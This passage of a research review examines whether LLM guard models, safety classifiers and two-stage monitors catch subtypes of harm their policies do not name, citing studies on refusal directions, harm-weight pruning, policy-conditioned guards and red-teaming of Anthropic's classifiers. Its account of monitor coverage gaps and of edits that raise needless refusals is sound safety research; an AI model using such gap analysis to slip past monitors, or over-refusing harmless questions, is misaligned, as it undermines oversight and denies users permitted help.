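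Refusals were less predictable. The models agreed less on which residuals caused them (0.59 to 0.80), and a residual could affect judgement and refusal very differently. In Qwen2.5, adding the hate residual increased judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of requests. The illegal activity residual increased judgements of harm by only 5.1 points but made it refuse 7.1%.

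This is close to the difference between the third and fourth premises of the argument for coverage. A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, and the gap varies by category. The refusal figures rest on small counts, about one request compared with seven, and on a search for phrases such as "I cannot", though a second set of 100 requests gave consistent results.

By construction, a residual contains none of the general harm direction in the layer where the researchers add it. But in later layers, most residuals moved the model's activity towards general harm more than random directions did. The signs specific to a category therefore seem to contribute to the general signal, which could help explain why a model recognises some kinds of harm more readily than others.

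The choice of pairs limits what these vectors can show about missed subtypes. The researchers kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. If the model answered a harmful request about an unusual weapon, for example, they left that request out of the data. The general harm vector therefore describes the harms that the model already refuses.

### Weights that serve many kinds of harm

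Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, changed the models' weights instead of their activity. They estimated how much each weight contributes to harmful answers and how much it matters for ordinary tasks. They then set to zero the weights in

S_harm \ S_benign

where S_harm contains the weights most important for harmful answers and S_benign those most important for ordinary ones. The second set works like an exemption in a policy, because a weight that belongs to both sets stays.

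Removing these weights, which made up only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers. This wasn't simply because the models refused more, since harmful answers also fell after the researchers had disabled refusals. General abilities mostly survived, although the models became worse at following instructions. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

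To find out whether different harms depend on the same weights, the researchers edited weights identified from one category and tested the model on another. They first excluded requests that belonged to both categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data, which is both malware and privacy violation. The edits transferred between almost all pairs of categories. For instance, editing weights identified from malware alone also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

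The sets of weights for malware and physical harm also had many members in common, while the sets for a harmful category and for trivia questions had almost none. This overlap is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than the similar probe directions, because it didn't come from a common baseline and because the edits changed what the models did.

The result does not guarantee coverage of every weapon, although malware and hate speech are even less alike than swords and crossbows. Transfer between categories is an average over the requests in each, so a large reduction in physical harm could still leave out some unusual weapon.

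Safety training seems to create much of the shared structure. The researchers removed weights from models before and after this training, allowing each the same small loss of accuracy on trivia questions. This reduced harmful answers by 92.2% in the safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 but by only 47.5% in the version without it.

OLMo 3 is an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, so the reduction can be measured at different stages of training. With refusals disabled and a somewhat larger loss of accuracy allowed, the reduction was 38.5% after training on example answers and 94.1% after the next stage, which trains the model to prefer good answers over bad ones. Orgad and colleagues caution that they would need a more controlled experiment to establish which part of the training was responsible.

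If training groups different harms together, the group contains whatever the developers trained the model to refuse, and its boundaries needn't match any dictionary category. The side effects fit this idea, since after the edit the models more often refused harmless questions about financial advice, a topic close to ones they had learned to refuse.

The edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. The ability to classify a request therefore depends on largely different weights from the ability to answer it. A developer who changes one ability can't assume the other has changed too.

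### A shared signal and a category name

Erasing "vehicle" barely affected cars, even though a car is a kind of vehicle, while changing the weights identified using malware also affected hate speech, which is not a kind of malware. This is most likely because the two edits changed different parts of the process. A safety-trained language model handles many harmful requests partly through the same weights, so changing those weights affects all of them. An image generator can draw a car without using whatever the word "vehicle" activates, so erasing "vehicle" affects only prompts close to that word.

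The two kinds of experiment also started from different data. The erasure methods started from a category name, while Orgad and colleagues used hundreds of harmful requests with full answers, which could reveal what the answers have in common. An image edit that started from pictures of many kinds of vehicle might spread further than one that started from a single word.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what a shared signal can and can't do. Suppose a chatbot adds a general harm score to a score for the specific topic and refuses when the total reaches 1. A developer then doubles the weight of the general score.

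| Request | General harm | Specific topic | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurting someone with a sword | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Hurting someone with a crossbow | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Hurting someone with a blowpipe | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Choosing a pension fund | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| The history of a medieval sword | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

After the change, the chatbot refuses requests about crossbows as well as swords, although the developer didn't mention either. Raising only the specific score for swords wouldn't have done this. The chatbot still answers the blowpipe request, because its harm score for that request is so small that it stays small when doubled. The chatbot also starts to refuse the pension question, much as the edited models refused more questions about financial advice.

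The question about the medieval sword isn't harmful, so changing a harm signal won't make the chatbot refuse it, even if the operator bans every question about weapons. A ban by topic depends on the model connecting "sword" with "weapon", and the erasure experiments suggest that editing a broader concept may not affect its subtypes. A ban on harmful requests doesn't depend on that connection, but it covers a subtype only if the model recognises the harm in requests about it.

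## Filters that read a written policy

Some guard models take the policy as part of their input, so an operator can extend a ban from swords to all weapons by editing a sentence. Whether the model then blocks requests about halberds depends on how well it applies the ban to weapons the policy doesn't name.

### From a definition to a verdict

*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents one such guard, describes the task as a function:

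(y, c) = G(S, x)

Here S is the policy (a list of category definitions) and x is the text to check. The verdict y is "safe" or "unsafe", and c is the category the text violates, if any.

Llama Guard 3 takes all of a policy's category definitions at once and returns a verdict with category codes, according to *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026). ShieldGemma takes one definition at a time and answers yes or no, so a policy with 14 categories requires 14 runs. The text counts as unsafe if any answer is yes.

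A policy may forbid help with making weapons without mentioning halberds, and the guard's training examples may not mention them either. But most of these guards started as general language models, which learned from ordinary text that a halberd is a weapon. Guard training then teaches the model to answer "unsafe" when a definition in the policy applies. If both kinds of training work, the guard flags a request for help making a halberd even though the policy names only the hypernym, "weapon", and the operator doesn't need to list any subtypes.

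Training can also undermine a guard model's use of the written policy. If every training example comes with the same policy S₀, the examples show only what G(S₀, x) should be. A model can get them all right by learning which texts are unsafe and ignoring S, and it will then do well until someone edits the policy.

### Guards compared with their base models

Liu and colleagues tested how guards handle unfamiliar policies. They compared five guards with the general-purpose chat models they were built on, and gave both kinds of model the category definitions for each test.

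The familiar policy was the MLCommons taxonomy. Two test sets followed it, Aegis 2.0 with about 1,960 prompts and AILuminate with 1,204. A third, Do-Not-Answer, has 939 requests that models should refuse. Some of its categories, such as illegal activity, overlap with MLCommons, but others, such as treating a chatbot as a human, do not. The unfamiliar policy, FinancialRisk, has 2,333 test prompts and eight categories, including confidential disclosure and misconduct in financial services.

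| Model | Recall, Aegis | Recall, Do-Not-Answer | Recall, financial | Precision, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Its base model | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Its base model | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Its base model | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
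| Its base model | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Its base model | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

On the financial policy, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 55% of the forbidden prompts and its base model caught 83%, with almost the same precision. The guard also missed more on Aegis, but there it raised fewer false alarms, with a precision of 0.93 compared with the base model's 0.77.

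Only part of the recall gap on the financial set comes from the unfamiliar policy. Llama Guard 3 8B was already 24 points behind its base model on Aegis, and it was 28 points behind on the financial set. The change in this gap is a fairer measure of the new policy's effect. In all five pairs, the guard did worse relative to its base model on the financial set than on Aegis, by 4 points for Llama Guard 3 8B, 7 for ShieldGemma 9B, 9 for Llama Guard 3 1B, and 14 for each of the other two.

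The 1B base model has very high recall because it flagged nearly everything. On the financial set, 62% of the prompts it flagged were harmless. Do-Not-Answer has no harmless prompts, so a model can reach a recall of 0.95 on it just by flagging indiscriminately.

Liu and colleagues conclude that guards consistently do worse than their base models on unseen policies. Their results for verdicts support this, except for the F1 scores of the 1B pair, but their results for naming categories do not. On the financial set, four of the five guards named the violated category better than their base models did. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 0.53 against 0.50, and ShieldGemma 2B had 0.44 against 0.19. (The paper's discussion gives some figures that differ from its tables, such as 0.38 for Llama Guard here.) The guards were evidently still using the definitions to some extent.

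This test changed the domain and the categories together, so it didn't isolate the effect of subtypes. Financial prompts contain specialised terms, such as "haircut" in ExpGuard's data, which a guard might miss even under a policy it usually applies well. A test of subtypes alone would keep the definition of "weapon" fixed and vary only the type of weapon in the prompts.

Miss rates also varied widely by category. Across seven models, the average miss rate was 57% for prompts about impartiality in financial services and 54% for confidential disclosure, but only 17% for personal information and 11% for social media headlines. Liu and colleagues attribute this variation to how much each category differs from the MLCommons categories. But Llama Guard 3 8B missed 47% of the defamation prompts, even though MLCommons also has a defamation category.

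### Training on altered policies

To make guards pay attention to the policy, Liu and colleagues gave each of 24,096 training prompts a second copy with an altered policy.

Category deletion removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. In one example, a question about injecting drugs violates category S5, controlled substances, but the right answer becomes S3 after two earlier categories are deleted. At least one violated category is always kept, so an unsafe prompt remains unsafe.

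Guideline editing changes the verdict on a prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, rewrote the policy to forbid prompts that had been labelled safe, either by extending a definition or by adding a category. For example, a question about whether people may eat any animal is safe under the original policy but unsafe once the policy has a category for the ethical treatment of animals.

Deletion produced 16,344 of the copies and editing produced 7,752. Each prompt with an edited policy appears twice in the training data, once labeled safe and once labeled unsafe, so a model that ignores the policy must get one of the two wrong. Such a model would misclassify at least 7,752 of the 48,192 examples, or 16%.

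| Model and training | Recall, Do-Not-Answer | Recall, financial | Precision, financial | F1, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, no guard training | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Altered policies | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B, no guard training | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
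| Altered policies | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Altered policies raised the Llama model's financial recall from 0.55 to 0.78. The model's F1 of 0.83 equals that of Granite Guardian, which has eight times as many parameters. Gemma's financial recall also rose, by 20 points, but its recall on Do-Not-Answer fell from 0.64 to 0.57, and its financial F1 ended just below that of the model with no guard training.

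The improvement didn't come from the larger dataset, because duplicating the original examples lowered the Llama model's financial recall to 0.51. Deletion alone raised it to 0.64. Editing alone raised it to 1.00, but half of the prompts the model flagged were harmless. A likely reason is that every edited policy came with the verdict "unsafe", so the model could learn to flag any prompt paired with an unfamiliar policy. Deletion adds 4,138 safe prompts with altered policies, which makes that shortcut unreliable.

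The method trains guards to follow a policy that becomes stricter. It never turns an unsafe prompt into a safe one, because an unsafe prompt may violate several categories and Liu and colleagues judged the necessary rewriting too error-prone to automate. The method therefore does little to help an operator who adds an exemption for museum pieces. Llama Guard's original training did include changes from "unsafe" to "safe".

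The researchers also used 800 separate financial prompts to validate their models during development, so the financial policy influenced their choices even though it was absent from the training data. In further tests, training with altered policies gave the Llama model higher recall than ordinary fine-tuning did, with 0.99 instead of 0.94 on medical prompts and 0.77 instead of 0.60 on AIR-Bench. However, both sets contain only unsafe prompts, and the model with no guard training had scored 0.95 on the medical set and 0.90 on AIR-Bench.

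### Training on many policies

Li and colleagues took the variety from existing datasets instead. They trained their guard, GSPR, on 19 taxonomies with 167 policies in total, including human resources rules from 11 technology companies. Each training prompt shows a sample of the categories from one taxonomy. It always includes the correct category and sometimes includes a catch-all called "others".

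GSPR writes out its reasoning before it answers. After a short phase of imitating another model's reasoning, it learns by trial and error. It produces several answers to the same prompt, each answer earns a reward, and training favours the answers that beat the group's average. The reward is

R = F × (α₁V + α₂K)

V is 1 if the verdict is right, and K is 1 if the category is right. F is 1 for an answer in the required format, 0.5 for one that runs on too long after the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The weights α₁ and α₂ sum to 1. With equal weights, a guard that checks a request about a halberd earns 1 for "unsafe, weapons", 0.5 for "unsafe, drugs" and 0 for "safe", so it scores higher for identifying the rule that applies than for only recognizing that the request is unsafe.

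Li and colleagues tested GSPR on four datasets outside its training data. The table shows how often each model gave the right verdict and the right category.

| Model | Right verdict | Right category |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.9% | 54.5% |
| GSPR built on Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.7% | 76.5% |
| GSPR built on Qwen3 8B | 93.1% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 89.0% | 71.2% |

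The training helped the older Qwen2.5 a lot and the newer Qwen3 very little. Qwen3 could already apply an unfamiliar policy almost as well as the finished guard. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that models much larger than theirs may also adapt to a new policy without special training.

A guard can also reach the right verdict without identifying the rule that applies. On HEx-PHI, one of the four datasets, the model with the best score for naming the category scored only 58.3%, but it gave the right verdict 97.2% of the time. A general signal of harm, like the shared signal in the previous section's experiments, would be enough to reach many of these verdicts, but not to enforce a ban that also covers harmless questions.

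Guards seem to name the right category much more often when they are shown varied policies. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5 to compare an older method, which puts a fixed policy in the prompt, with a version of GSPR trained with the same rewards. On the new datasets, the fixed-policy guard named the right category 25.2% of the time and the GSPR guard 74.1%. Format may explain part of this difference, because the GSPR prompt also told the model to name a category. Llama Guard 3 8B scored only 6.0% because it kept answering in its own fixed format.

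Other work from 2026 also trains guards on changing policies. *SingGuard* (2026) has a default taxonomy of 8 broad dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 specific risks, which operators can replace. Its training data include counterfactual labels, the verdicts that would apply under a different policy. *UniGuard* (2026) reports a more modest effect for a guard with 0.6 billion parameters. Adding policies from one benchmark's training set raised the guard's score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26 but made little difference on two others. Training on written policies seems to help most with policies of the same kind.

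An operator might also try to improve the guard by writing a longer policy. *PL-Guard* (2026), which converts a policy into logical rules, compared a minimal version with a detailed one on XSTest. Refusals of safe questions fell from 16.4% to 14.4%, and failures on unsafe ones fell from 2.0% to 0.5%. An even more detailed policy did no better. If the researchers used all of XSTest's questions, the detailed policy changed the outcome for about five safe questions and three unsafe ones, which is too few to tell whether spelling out subtypes helps.

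### Examples written from a policy

Some developers also use the policy to produce training data. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard from the gaming platform Roblox. Its developers gave a language model the company's policy and had it write requests that might violate it in each category. Three other models answered the requests, and further models labelled the results. This produced 173,831 of the guard's 384,233 training examples. The rest came from public datasets, which kept their own category systems.

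Without the examples written from the policy, the guard's F1 on the Roblox benchmark fell from 79.6% to 20.3%, even though the prompt still contained the category definitions. The guard had also lost 45% of its training data, and the reduced version failed to produce any valid answers on another benchmark, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the policy. GPT-4o scored 66.3% on the Roblox benchmark, which suggests that a more capable model can do much better with the definitions alone.

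Roblox's score of 79.6% does not measure performance on an unseen policy, because the guard had been trained on examples written from the policy it was tested on. Nandwana and colleagues base their claim about new taxonomies on the guard's results on public benchmarks. Their own benchmark also has too few examples to show coverage of each category. It has 892 violations in 22 categories, but eight categories have fewer than ten examples each, including intellectual property, which has one.

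In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on examples. They tested guards on GuardZoo, a benchmark with 15 categories of harm, before and after training on it. Llama Guard 3 8B's F1 for naming categories rose from 13.8% to 70.4%, and ShieldGemma 9B's from 48.4% to 71.1%. Llama Guard's verdicts improved much less than its category naming, from 70.0% to 88.2% correct.

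Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also learn from examples written from a policy, which the company calls a constitution, that lists allowed and disallowed classes of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. Examples from both classes make the classifier less likely to rely on the word "mustard", much as Xue and colleagues' trigger-based examples did for harmless wording.

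The wording of a class still affects what the filter catches. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a rule that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention defines by a list. Taken alone, that rule covers only the chemicals on the list, which doesn't include chlorine. If a rule names a broader class, coverage depends partly on which members the language model includes in the examples it writes.

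Willison (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, quotes the original paper's claim that developers can quickly adapt the classifier to new threats by updating the constitution. But they must still generate new examples and retrain the classifier after each update.

### Two-stage monitors

Running a large guard on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so developers often run a lighter check first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's version, in which a small classifier screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can have a high false-alarm rate because it never refuses a conversation itself.

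In one version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the average is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. A later version replaced the small classifier with a probe that reads the answering model's internal activity and adds almost no compute. This version flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation of classifiers, and used less than a fortieth as much compute as a single classifier that checked everything.

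Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues don't report recall for each kind of weapon, so the result shows how well the system resists determined attackers but not how evenly it covers subtypes.

In Anthropic's system, both stages check for the same forbidden content. In OpenAI's biology monitors, as the company described them in 2025, a fast classifier first checks only whether the conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines where the content falls in a more detailed taxonomy of biological threats, and therefore whether to block it.

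Checking for a broad topic first makes subtypes easier to catch. A classifier may not connect an unusual pathogen with biological weapons, but it will probably flag the conversation as being about biology. A more detailed second stage can then let the harmless conversations through. But as in *Deep Ignorance*, the second stage can't recover what the first one missed. Suppose a weapons monitor's topic check catches 99% of sword requests and 60% of halberd requests, and its second stage blocks 95% of what it receives. The monitor then blocks 94% of the sword requests but only 57% of the halberd requests.

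Mo and colleagues built a system that similarly goes from broad to narrow. A router assigns each conversation to any of five domains, such as cybersecurity or physical harm, or to none. A separate expert model for each domain then names the specific categories. On data from the same sources as its training set, the largest version scored 72.2% on naming categories, barely above the best single guard's 71.8%. On data from two other sources, it scored 53.0%, compared with 46.4% for the best single guard. It was barely better on those new sources at deciding whether a text was unsafe at all, with an F1 of 66.3% against 66.1%.

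### Tests with held-out subtypes

None of these studies isolates hyponymy, and no published experiment appears to have done so. An experimenter would need to give a text filter only the broad category, in its definition or its training data, and test it on subtypes that appeared in neither.

The nearest experiment trains a filter on some subtypes and tests it on their siblings. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small classifier to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. They then trained a second version without any examples about four randomly chosen topics. Both versions learned from the labels "safe" and "unsafe", without a written policy. The table gives F1 scores on the four topics.

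| Topic | Included in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |

Performance barely fell on three of the four topics, which is the best available evidence that a text filter can catch kinds of harm missing from its training data. Islam and Surdeanu infer that their classifier learned general signs of unsafe behaviour instead of memorising the vocabulary of each topic.

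The topics that remained in training could also explain the result. The researchers left out disinformation but kept a separate topic for misinformation that causes material harm. Fraud and violence also resemble some of the remaining topics, including cyberattacks and hate speech. Copyright violations, the topic on which performance suffered, have no match as close. With only four topics and one run, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it matches the other experiments in which generalisation followed similarity.

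The drop for copyright may also be worse than it looks. If each score covers only unsafe prompts, precision is always 100% and an F1 of F corresponds to a recall of F/(2 − F). The classifier would then have caught only 45% of the copyright prompts, down from 77%. Islam and Surdeanu call the lower score "still reasonable" for an unseen topic. They don't report how often the second version flagged safe prompts, so it is unclear whether it kept its high scores on the other topics by flagging more prompts of every kind.

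Hate speech researchers have tested detectors on held-out subtypes for longer. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024) divides hate speech by the group it targets. In one test, the training posts concerned men, women, gay people, Christians, Jews, Black people and people with mental illness, and the test posts concerned Muslims and white people. A second test held out women and Black people instead. Varying the held-out groups helps because some may resemble the training groups more than others. But these detectors also learned from sibling subtypes, not from the broad category alone.

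Chiril, Pamungkas and colleagues (2021), in *Emotionally Informed Hate Speech Detection*, came closer to starting from the hypernym by training models on general hate speech datasets and testing them on specific kinds, such as misogyny and xenophobia. They concluded that existing datasets can be a first step towards detecting a specific kind that has no labelled examples. However, a general dataset may already contain misogynist posts, so the models may have been trained on examples of the kinds they were tested on.
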